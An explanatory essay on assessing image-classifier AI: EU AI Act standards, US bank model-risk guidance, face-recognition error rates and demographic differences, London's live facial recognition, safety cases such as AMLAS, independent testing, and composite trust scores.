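A harmonised standard gives providers a practical way to show that they comply with the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write the standard at the European Commission's request. The Commission then reviews the text and, if it reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that its system meets the requirements the standard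 covers unless there is evidence to the contrary.

The first such standard, EN 18286, became applicable on October 14, 2026, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. It covers the provider's quality management system, including documentation and control over the system's lifecycle. CEN-CENELEC's claim in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything" is an overstatement as far as accuracy is concerned. A company could follow every procedure in the standard and still produce a classifier that misses a third of pneumonias, though good procedures should make it more likely that someone notices.

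The accuracy standard is much less advanced. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, gives August 4, 2026 as the start of work on it. DIN gives the same date for the robustness standard. An earlier project combining accuracy and robustness began in September 2025, but its summary on another DIN project page now describes transparency, so the committee seems to have reorganised the work. The cybersecurity standard is further along. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists a formal enquiry from May 2026 and planned publication in January 2027.

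Even when finished, the accuracy standard probably won't set a minimum score for detecting pneumonia. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector". A standard that covers both credit scoring and radiology can include rules for choosing and reporting a metric, but it can hardly require a sensitivity of 90%. The provider and, for medical devices, the notified body would still decide what score is acceptable.

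It therefore matters who drafts these standards. On November 27, 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how they are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The Omnibus allows notified bodies for medical devices to assess high-risk AI under certain conditions for 18 months after it came into force on July 27, 2026. That period ends in late January 2028, about six months before the delayed obligations for medical devices begin. To continue these assessments after January, notified bodies will presumably need a designation under the AI Act itself, which they can already apply for.

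If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements unless the design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The assessment requirement could discourage useful updates. A company whose classifier performs poorly on a new scanner might retrain the network, but it would have to go through the whole assessment if that counts as a significant design change. It could avoid the assessment by leaving the network unchanged. Medical device law would still require the company to deal with safety problems, so the incentive to avoid updates is weaker in medicine than in credit scoring.

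The Omnibus narrows the Act in two other ways that matter for imaging. AI that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts automatically as a safety component if its failure doesn't endanger anyone (European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). A network that sorts stored X-rays by body part might be one example. The Commission can also set aside individual AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection.

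### Image classifiers in banks

Banks use image classifiers to detect forged identity documents, read cheques, and compare a new customer's selfie with their passport photo. Insurers use similar networks to estimate repair costs from photographs of damaged cars. A mistake can cost money directly, but the amount varies enormously. Misreading one digit might add $10 or $10,000 to a cheque.

For 15 years, the main US guidance on such tools was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011. It applied to models of all kinds, from loan pricing to fraud detection. On April 17, 2026, these agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models (*Model Risk Management*,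 OCC, 2026).

The new guidance is less demanding. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that doesn't follow it won't face supervisory criticism for that reason alone. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A classifier that converts a passport photograph into a probability of forgery fits this definition reasonably well. The guidance covers AI models but excludes generative and agentic ones because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that replaces its forgery classifier with a general-purpose AI model that can read images might therefore move the same task outside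 the guidance. The OCC plans to ask for comments on banks' use of such models.

The guidance keeps the three main parts of model validation. Suppose a bank uses a purchased network to check 100,000 passports a year, of which 500 are forged.

The first part, conceptual soundness, means that the design, data and assumptions suit the task. The bank would want to know whether the training data included the passports its customers use, and whether the network relies on security features or something incidental, such as the background of the forger's photograph. For models that are hard to analyse theoretically, the guidance suggests measures of interpretability or comparison with other models.

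The second part, outcomes analysis, compares the network's answers with what turned out to be true. If the network flags 90% of the forgeries and 2% of the genuine passports, it raises 2,440 alarms, of which 450 are correct. It misses the other 50 forgeries. The bank may learn about them only when someone uses the accounts for fraud, a delay like the one a hospital faces before missed cancers appear. Random checks help less here because forgeries are rare. A random sample of 1,000 from the 97,560 passports the network passed has a 60% chance of containing no forgeries.

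The third part is ongoing monitoring, which covers changes in customers, products and data. If customers start photographing their passports at home instead of handing them to a bank clerk, the images change, and the old test results may no longer apply. According to the guidance, using a model beyond its original purpose adds uncertainty and may call for more analysis. This resembles the FDA's concept of intended use, although the bank itself decides how much analysis is enough.

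All three depend on what the guidance calls effective challenge, a critical review by objective experts. The reviewers need enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to stay objective, and enough influence to get changes made. SR 11-7 had said that validators should generally not be responsible for developing or using the model. SR 26-2 puts less weight on that separation, and says the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation.

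This principle is sensible, but it's harder for an examiner to check. An organisation chart shows whether the validation team reports to the head of development, but someone has to read a review and understand the model to judge whether the review was rigorous.

A bank that buys the network from a vendor still needs to validate it. Even if the vendor refuses to disclose its code or training data, the guidance advises the bank to understand the model's design and performance and to monitor its results.

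The amount of testing should also match the model's importance. Under SR 26-2, this importance, called materiality, depends on the model's purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects. A network that only sorts images into folders needs light checks, but the same network would need much stricter ones if it opened accounts without human review, even though its NetTrustScore would be the same.

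### Two error rates for a face match

Face recognition differs from ordinary image classification because there is no fixed list of labels. A network converts each face into a list of numbers, and a program compares two such lists to produce a similarity score $s$. If the score reaches a threshold $t$, the system declares a match. Testers measure two error rates:

$$\text{FMR}(t)=P(s\ge t\mid \text{different people}),\qquad \text{FNMR}(t)=P(s<t\mid \text{same person}).$$

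The false match rate (FMR) corresponds to 1 minus specificity, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) corresponds to 1 minus sensitivity. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, so neither is informative without the other.

At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and a false non-match rate of 1%, a bank with 100,000 honest applicants would wrongly reject about 1,000 of them. A thief who presents one randomly chosen stolen passport has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching its portrait. With 1,000 stolen passports, the thief has about a 10% chance that at least one matches, and could improve the odds by choosing passports of people they resemble. The false match rate measures accidental resemblance, which is only part of the bank's risk.

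The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of these error rates. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers with images the developers don't have, including visa photographs, police mugshots and pictures from border crossings. For one-to-one comparisons, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give the same false match rate, such as one in a million, and then compares the false non-match rates. This prevents developers from improving their results by choosing a lenient threshold.

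Testing such low rates requires many comparisons but far fewer people. By the rule of three, showing that the false match rate is below one in a million takes about three million comparisons without a false match. A collection with one photograph each of 2,450 people provides that many pairs. These pairs aren't independent, though, because each person appears in 2,449 of them, so one person with a very common type of face could cause many false matches. This is less of a problem in NIST's collections, which contain millions of people.

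NIST measures performance and doesn't certify products. Its results apply to the software version the developer submitted, tested with NIST's images and threshold. A company that sells a different version, or connects the software to a cheap camera, can't apply the result to its product without further testing.

### Differences between groups

A single false match rate can hide large differences between groups of people. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) of NIST tested 189 algorithms on more than 18 million images in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some groups as for others. The rates were generally highest for West African, East African and East Asian faces and lowest for Eastern European ones. Women usually had more false matches than men.

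Some algorithms from Chinese developers didn't have the higher rate for East Asian faces. This suggests training data may be part of the cause, although the study didn't test that directly. Differences in false non-matches were much smaller, usually less than a factor of three, and depended more on photo quality.

These differences affect the choice of threshold. If a bank sets its threshold for an average false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the rate for one group might be 1 in 1,000. People in that group would face ten times the average risk of a stranger passing as them. The bank could raise the threshold until every group had a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, but it would then reject more honest customers from all groups.

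The choice of pairs also affects the average. A test that compares randomly chosen people includes many easy pairs, such as a young man and an old woman. A thief wouldn't attempt most of those impersonations. Testing only pairs of the same sex and similar age and origin gives a higher false match rate, which is closer to what a bank needs to know.

### Tests with masks and photographs

A person who holds someone else's photograph up to the camera isn't an accidental false match. Engineers call this a presentation attack, or spoofing, and many systems include separate software to detect it. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 specifies how to test that software. The central measure is the attack presentation classification error rate, calculated for each type of attack:

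$$\text{APCER}_k=\frac{\text{attacks of type } k \text{ accepted as genuine}}{\text{all attacks of type } k}.$$

A second rate measures how often the software rejects genuine users as attacks. Both rates are needed because software that rejected everyone would detect every attack.

Calculating the error rate separately for each type of attack is important because attackers choose their method, so the rate for the worst type is more relevant than the average. Suppose a laboratory makes 200 attempts each with printed photographs, replayed videos and silicone masks, and the software accepts none of the photographs, 2 of the videos and 40 of the masks. A trust score that averaged over all 600 attempts would reflect an error rate of 7%, even though an attacker with a mask succeeds 20% of the time.

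Even the observed rate of zero for photographs is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%, by the rule of three. A criminal who can try again with new accounts might find that rate acceptable.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test and report results but doesn't set a pass mark, so a claim that a product "complies" with it can be hard to interpret. A buyer has to ask which attacks the laboratory tried, how many times it tried each, and what error rates it found. The standard covers attacks made in front of the camera but not fake video fed directly into the software, which has become a serious concern for banks that open accounts online.

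In 2023, NIST tested 82 algorithms that used only ordinary images or video against nine types of attack. Results varied widely between attack types, and few developers did well on the harder ones. A good result against printed photographs therefore gives little information about performance against masks.

### Searching a crowd

The police often have a harder task than a bank. They compare each passer-by with everyone on a watchlist, so each face gets many chances to match by accident. With $N$ people on the list and independent comparisons, the probability of at least one false match is

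$$1-(1-\text{FMR})^N\approx N\times\text{FMR}$$

when the result is small. The approximation shows why a false match rate of one in a million isn't enough to judge a deployment. With 10,000 people on the watchlist, about 1 in 100 innocent passers-by would cause an alert.

In a hypothetical system that illustrates how an operator's choices interact, similarity scores run from 0 to 100. Scores for different people are normally distributed with a mean of 20, and scores for the same person with a mean of 80, both with a standard deviation of 8. Poor light lowers the mean for the same person to 70 and leaves the other distribution unchanged.

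| Watchlist | Light | Threshold | People on the list who are missed | Innocent passers-by who cause an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Good | 60 | 0.6% | 1 in 3,500 |
| 10,000 | Good | 60 | 0.6% | 1 in 350 |
| 1,000 | Poor | 60 | 11% | 1 in 3,500 |
| 1,000 | Poor | 50 | 0.6% | 1 in 12 |

The network is the same in all four rows. Lowering the threshold in poor light restores the detection rate, but it raises false alerts from about 6 to about 1,700 in a crowd of 20,000. A laboratory result certifies at most one row of such a table. An operator who changes the threshold, the watchlist or the camera needs new measurements, because real scores don't follow normal curves exactly, and the fit is worst at the extremes, where false matches occur.

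### Live face recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police has used live face recognition long enough that tests can be compared with practice. Cameras scan people walking past, and after an alert, officers decide whether to stop the person. The UK isn't in the EU, so the AI Act's strict limits on real-time police use in public places don't apply.

Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six of the force's early trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. Of the 42 alerts they could analyse, officers dismissed 16 as not credible and failed to find 4 of the people in the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22 people, and identity checks confirmed 8 of the matches, or 19% of the 42 alerts.

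The police had described the error rate as about 1 in 1,000. They divided false alerts by all the faces the cameras had scanned, while the researchers looked only at alerts. Hardly anyone in a crowd is on a watchlist, so both the police figure and the researchers' result can be right. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the researchers' figure, though a passer-by might care most about the police one.

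The force later used a newer algorithm, which the National Physical Laboratory tested for *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023). About 400 volunteers whose photographs were on the watchlist walked past the cameras among the public during real deployments. At a threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89% of them. About 1 in 6,000 passers-by would cause a false alert with 10,000 people on the watchlist, and about 1 in 60,000 with 1,000 people, which is the tenfold difference the formula predicts.

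Error rates were much lower in NIST's tests with good photographs. In 2018, the best algorithm failed to find the right person in only 0.2% of searches through a database of millions of mugshots, while the London system missed 11% of the volunteers. Street conditions don't explain the whole gap, because the two tests used different algorithms and NIST counted a search as successful without requiring the score to pass a strict threshold. But some loss of accuracy is almost inevitable in a crowd, where people turn their heads, walk in shadow and block one another from view.

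The threshold also affected fairness. The National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups at 0.6, but at 0.58 and below, Black volunteers triggered significantly more false alerts than white or Asian volunteers. A police force could therefore cite the 0.6 result accurately and still introduce this disparity by lowering the threshold slightly to catch more suspects.

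Routine use has produced fewer false alerts than the figures for a threshold of 0.6 would suggest. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and reported ten false alerts out of roughly 2,000. A false-alert rate of 1 in 6,000 would have produced about 500. The most likely explanation is that the force used a stricter threshold of 0.64, at which the study had found no false alerts.

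The routine figures can't show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed, because nobody records those misses. Raising the threshold can only increase that number. To measure it, the force would have to send volunteers past the cameras again with its current threshold, watchlist and lighting.

Eight of the ten people in the false alerts were Black. The force considered the imbalance not statistically significant, and ten cases are very few. But if false alerts were equally likely for everyone, the chance that eight or more of the ten would be Black would reach 5% only if about half of the people scanned were Black. Judging the result therefore requires an estimate of what share of the people scanned were Black.

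The algorithm may not be the only cause. False matches occur mostly between people of similar appearance, so the chance of a false alert for someone in group $g$ is roughly

$$N_g\times\text{FMR}_g ,$$

where $N_g$ is the number of people from that group on the watchlist. If one group has four times as many entries as another, its members will face about four times as many false alerts per person scanned, even with an algorithm whose false match rate is the same for both. NIST can measure $\text{FMR}_g$ in a laboratory, but the police decide $N_g$ each time they draw up a watchlist.

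## Putting together the evidence for a sign-off

A hospital that has a sensitivity figure, a trust score and a regulator's clearance for a classifier must still decide whether to use it on its own patients. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system in a stated use to the supporting evidence, and lists the assumptions the claim depends on. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the claim concerns safety. The UK requires safety cases in defence, nuclear power and rail, and the NHS in England requires them for health IT, as Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) explain in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*.

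The argument starts with a broad claim, such as "this software is safe to use in our X-ray department", and divides it into narrower claims until each rests on something a reviewer can check, such as a test report. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), sets out a method for building this kind of argument for a machine-learning component.

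AMLAS has six stages. The team first defines how the component could contribute to harm, then turns that into measurable requirements. Next, it sets requirements for the data, trains the model, verifies it on data the developers haven't seen, and finally tests and monitors it in the complete system. Each stage has a template argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a car's emergency braking system and reports that the whole process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

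### From waiting times to pass marks

In an invented example, a hospital has 200 adult chest X-rays waiting each morning, 10 of them urgent. Radiologists read 20 an hour in order of arrival, so the average wait is five hours. The hospital wants a classifier to move urgent cases to the front of the queue, and radiologists will still read every image.

With a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the classifier flags 9 urgent X-rays and 19 others. Radiologists finish these 28 in 1.4 hours, so the flagged patients wait 42 minutes on average. The urgent patient whom the classifier misses now has to wait behind them. If the classifier flags $F$ images and radiologists read $r$ an hour, a missed patient's average wait increases by

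$$\frac{F}{2r},$$

which is also 42 minutes here. False alarms therefore harm the patients whom the software misses.

Suppose the hospital accepts an average extra wait of at most one hour. The classifier can then flag no more than 40 images a day. If it finds all 10 urgent cases, it can raise at most 30 false alarms among the other 190 patients, which requires a specificity of about 84%. The hospital rounds this up to 85%.

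No such calculation gives the minimum sensitivity. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing acceptable risk on an existing system, on standards, or on the views of experts and users. Here, the clinicians also choose the minimum sensitivity, 85%. The hospital needs both limits, because flagging every X-ray would meet this minimum but leave the queue as it was.

### Six claims to support

The hospital writes down its pass marks before anyone runs the test. Over 40 days, it collects 8,000 recent X-rays from its own machines, including 400 urgent ones.

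| Claim | Evidence | Pass mark | What a trust score adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier finds enough urgent cases | Its answers on the 8,000 X-rays | 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity entirely above 85% | Nothing towards the pass mark, but low marks identify confident misses to investigate |
| It works at this hospital | Results for each X-ray machine, then two weeks of running without showing staff the answers | Interval for sensitivity above 75% on each machine; no lost or mismatched results | A lower average for urgent cases than in the maker's test would be a warning |
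| It works for each patient group | Sensitivity by age, sex and ethnicity | Interval above 75% in every group | Group averages may suggest where to look |
| Its confidence is usable | Stated probabilities compared with how often patients were urgent | A gap of at most 10 percentage points at each confidence level | Nothing, since exaggerated confidence can raise the score |
| Staff respond properly | A four-week trial, and a reader study that includes urgent cases the classifier missed | 90% of flagged images read within two hours; readers' sensitivity on missed cases at most 5 points lower than without the software | Nothing |
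| The hospital will notice a decline | Monthly comparison with radiologists' reports | An investigation whenever the classifier flags fewer than 85% of urgent cases | The average for urgent cases may fall before answers change |

NetTrustScore can't support the first claim because it doesn't depend on the hospital's threshold for flagging. If the classifier gives an urgent X-ray a 30% probability of being urgent, the mark is 0.30 whether the threshold is 20%, which catches the case, or 40%, which misses it.

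Suppose the classifier finds 360 of the 400 urgent cases and correctly labels 91% of the others as non-urgent. The interval for sensitivity is 87% to 93%, and the one for specificity is 90% to 92%, so both pass. But among patients over 80, it finds only 48 of 60 urgent cases. The interval for sensitivity there is 68% to 88%, so the classifier fails for this group. It would have had to find at least 52 of the 60 to pass.

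The failure doesn't prove that the classifier is worse for older patients, because 60 cases leave a lot of uncertainty. The hospital could collect more cases before deciding. If it left these patients out of the scheme, it would have to reserve early reading time for them, because their X-rays would otherwise wait behind everyone else's flagged ones.

The hospital also decides in advance how it will respond to each failure, and it counts missing evidence as a failure. It withholds approval if the software fails the overall sensitivity or specificity test or the reader study, if the software was changed after the test, or if there is evidence that the developers had seen the test images. If the software fails only the confidence test, the hospital can hide the confidence number and keep the flag.

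Monitoring is easier here than in the biopsy example because radiologists read every X-ray and most correct answers arrive within a day. In a month with 300 urgent cases, the hospital investigates if the classifier flags fewer than 255 of them. If sensitivity had fallen to 80%, this rule would have about a 98% chance of detecting the drop in the first month. If sensitivity were still 90%, the rule would raise a false alarm in less than 1% of months. However, the radiologists see the flags before they write their reports, so someone should occasionally check a sample of X-rays without seeing the flags.

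### Experience with real systems

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes uses of AMLAS for wildfire alerts, emergency braking and an AI system that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis. In the sepsis project, the hardest work was defining unsafe treatment and how the software could contribute to it. AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, so a team has to combine it with a safety case for the wider system. The paper also describes choosing precise metrics, justifying the data and monitoring the system over its lifetime as open problems.

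Jia and colleagues built a safety case for the wider system in which an NHS hospital used Paige Prostate Suite, software that analyses images of prostate biopsies. Regulators had already authorised the software, but the team still found hazards that came from how the hospital used it. For example, the hospital removed patients' identities before sending images to the software, so results could have been matched to the wrong patient. Testing the network's accuracy would not have revealed this hazard, which IT staff dealt with by creating a separate link for each patient.

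Another hazard was that the software could correctly label an image as suspicious while its marker pointed to harmless tissue. In an earlier study, a pathologist who saw such a marker changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign. A later version of the software added a map of all the suspicious tissue, and Jia and colleagues rated the remaining risk as minor.

Their safety case was incomplete. It left the lowest-level claims for the hospital's evaluation teams to support, and its probability estimates were only "low", "medium" or "high". The team hadn't measured whether pathologists relied too much on the software, and two of its members had ties to Paige. For these reasons, a hospital should treat the work mainly as a guide to the evidence it needs.

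In *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) discussed AMLAS with two makers of medical AI. Both makers tended to treat good performance figures as proof of safety. The researchers wanted more guidance on patient groups, the hospital's responsibilities, and monitoring. Two companies are a small sample, but NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* has since added advice specific to healthcare.

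### When a safety case becomes paperwork

A safety case can create false confidence. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official review, says it missed obvious risks and contributed to a culture of "paper safety". His review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases".

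In a related criticism, summarised in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), the engineer Nancy Leveson argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe may look only for evidence that supports that conclusion. Habli, Hawkins and Alexander (2021), in *Safety Cases*, accept that this risk is credible, although two of them helped to develop AMLAS. They also note that nobody has established whether most safety activities are effective or worth their cost.

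Safety cases for AI are often vague. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews 112 studies and finds that many claims compare a system with a baseline without giving numerical thresholds. Many also don't specify how recent or independent their evidence is. The hospital's pass marks address the first problem, because nobody can later call a sensitivity of 80% adequate without openly changing the rule. But they don't make the evidence independent if the company chose the test images.

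### Who should run the test

Developers who know the test images can correct the network's answers on those images without fixing the general weakness behind the errors. AMLAS therefore requires teams to hide the verification data from the developers and log how they did so. Hawkins and colleagues want verification to be more independent of development when the danger is greater. A low-risk tool may need only separate data, while a more critical one may need a separate team or organisation.

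For the X-ray queue, the hospital could keep the 8,000 images and let a university or testing laboratory run a locked version of the software on them. The company would receive the results but not the images. If the software failed and the company retrained it, the evaluator would need new images, because even a summary of the failures could guide the changes.

The evaluator also has to control the labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled the labels by discussing their disagreements instead of by majority vote. If a company could choose between such methods after seeing the results, it could improve its score without changing the network. The test plan should therefore specify the labeling method in advance, and the radiologists should label the images without seeing the software's answers.

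*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that developers who argue for their own system may unintentionally choose tests that are unlikely to reveal its dangers. With X-rays, they could include too many advanced cases with obvious signs. The hospital isn't entirely neutral either, because it wants a shorter queue. According to an NHS case study, the adopting organisation is responsible for deciding whether a technology is suitable, but the hospital can ask someone else to produce the evidence. As a precedent, NHS England's *Planning and implementing real world AI evaluations* describes independent evaluations of AI tools in use, covering safety, accuracy and six other areas.

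Fresh data can be hard to get, which is why one of the makers in Laher and colleagues' study called separating verification data "tricky". The other maker runs its breast screening model at each new site and recalibrates it if necessary. That is sensible, but the images used for recalibration can't also be used for the final test.

### Composite scores

An assurance case takes time to build and to read. Several research groups have proposed a quicker alternative, a composite score that combines accuracy with qualities such as fairness, robustness and explainability.

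The FRIES Trust Score takes its name from fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety. For risks in each area, an assessor rates occurrence ($O$), significance ($S$) and detection ($D$) from 0 to 10, where 10 is entirely trustworthy. The score for a risk is

$$\sqrt[3]{O\times S\times D}.$$

Lamarr Institute's *The FRIES Trust Score* uses the example of software that selects job applicants. The software's fairness ratings of 9, 5 and 8 produce a score of 7.11. By the same formula, the other four areas score 5.19, 6.87, 6.00 and 5.52. The paper gives a total of 6.24 but doesn't list the weights. Equal weights would give 6.14, and other weights could give anything from 5.19 to 7.11.

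In FRIES, a rating of 0 can reduce the total to 0, so that a disastrous result isn't hidden. But a rating of 1 doesn't trigger this safeguard. If one area gets ratings of 1 and the other four get 10, the total with equal weights is 8.2, but changing a 1 to a 0 would make it 0. The ratings are also people's judgements, and according to the article, how to reduce this subjectivity is an open question.

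The algorithm in *A Framework Quantifying Trustworthiness of Supervised Machine and Deep Learning Models*, by Huertas Celdran, Kreischer and colleagues, calculates more of its score automatically. It covers fairness, explainability, robustness and accountability, and anyone can use it through a web application. It is designed for tables of data, so a hospital would have to adapt it for X-rays.

Some of its fairness measures would also suit the X-ray queue poorly. One compares how often two groups receive a favourable result. If 10% of patients over 80 are urgent but only 4% of younger ones are, a perfect classifier would flag the groups at different rates and get a lower score as a result. Another penalises training data with unequal class sizes, which are normal when urgent cases are rare. The algorithm also compares error rates between groups, which is much closer to what the hospital needs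 to know.

Even with suitable measures, the weights can decide which product wins. Suppose two X-ray classifiers have these scores from 0 to 1:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Fairness | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Explainability | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.775 | 0.75 |
| Total with 40% for fairness and 20% for each other part | 0.68 | 0.76 |
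| Lowest part | 0.30 | 0.60 |

With equal weights, A wins and would clear a pass mark of 0.7 despite its very low fairness score. If fairness gets more than about 29% of the weight and the other components share the rest equally, B wins, even though neither classifier has changed. *FederatedTrust* (2023), which describes a composite score for models trained across several organisations, acknowledges that good weights are hard to choose because improving one component can worsen another.

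The French research programme Confiance.ai examined this problem in more depth. In *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023) point out that trustworthiness can't strictly be measured because, unlike length, it has no reference quantity for comparison. They propose arranging the relevant qualities in a tree, choosing a metric for each, converting the results to a common scale from 0 to 1 that reflects users' preferences, and combining them.

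The usual weighted sum assumes that the qualities don't interact, which Mattioli and colleagues call "a major limitation". They suggest the Choquet integral, which also gives weights to combinations. A hospital might decide that accuracy without fairness is worth only 0.2, while both together are worth 1. Counting just these two parts, classifier A would get full credit for the 0.30 that both reach and one fifth of the credit for its additional accuracy:

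$$0.30+0.2\times(0.95-0.30)=0.43 .$$

A simple average would give 0.625. The new formula makes the weakness harder to hide, but someone still had to choose the 0.2. This final step was still in progress when Mattioli and colleagues published their paper.

Composites help buyers. A hospital comparing 15 products can't study 15 assurance cases in detail, and a shared list of qualities makes it harder for a company to report only its best result. NHS Midlands and Lancashire CSU's *From Ethics to Assurance* argues for a mark that patients, clinicians and hospital boards would recognise immediately, and compares the checks behind it to the MOT, the UK's regular vehicle inspection.

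The comparison suggests that requiring a minimum score in every part would be better than averaging. A car with dangerous brakes fails its MOT however good its lights are. If a composite required at least 0.5 in every part, classifier A would fail whatever the weights, and a buyer could see that it failed on fairness. The hospital could use such a score to shortlist products, then test those on its own 8,000 X-rays.
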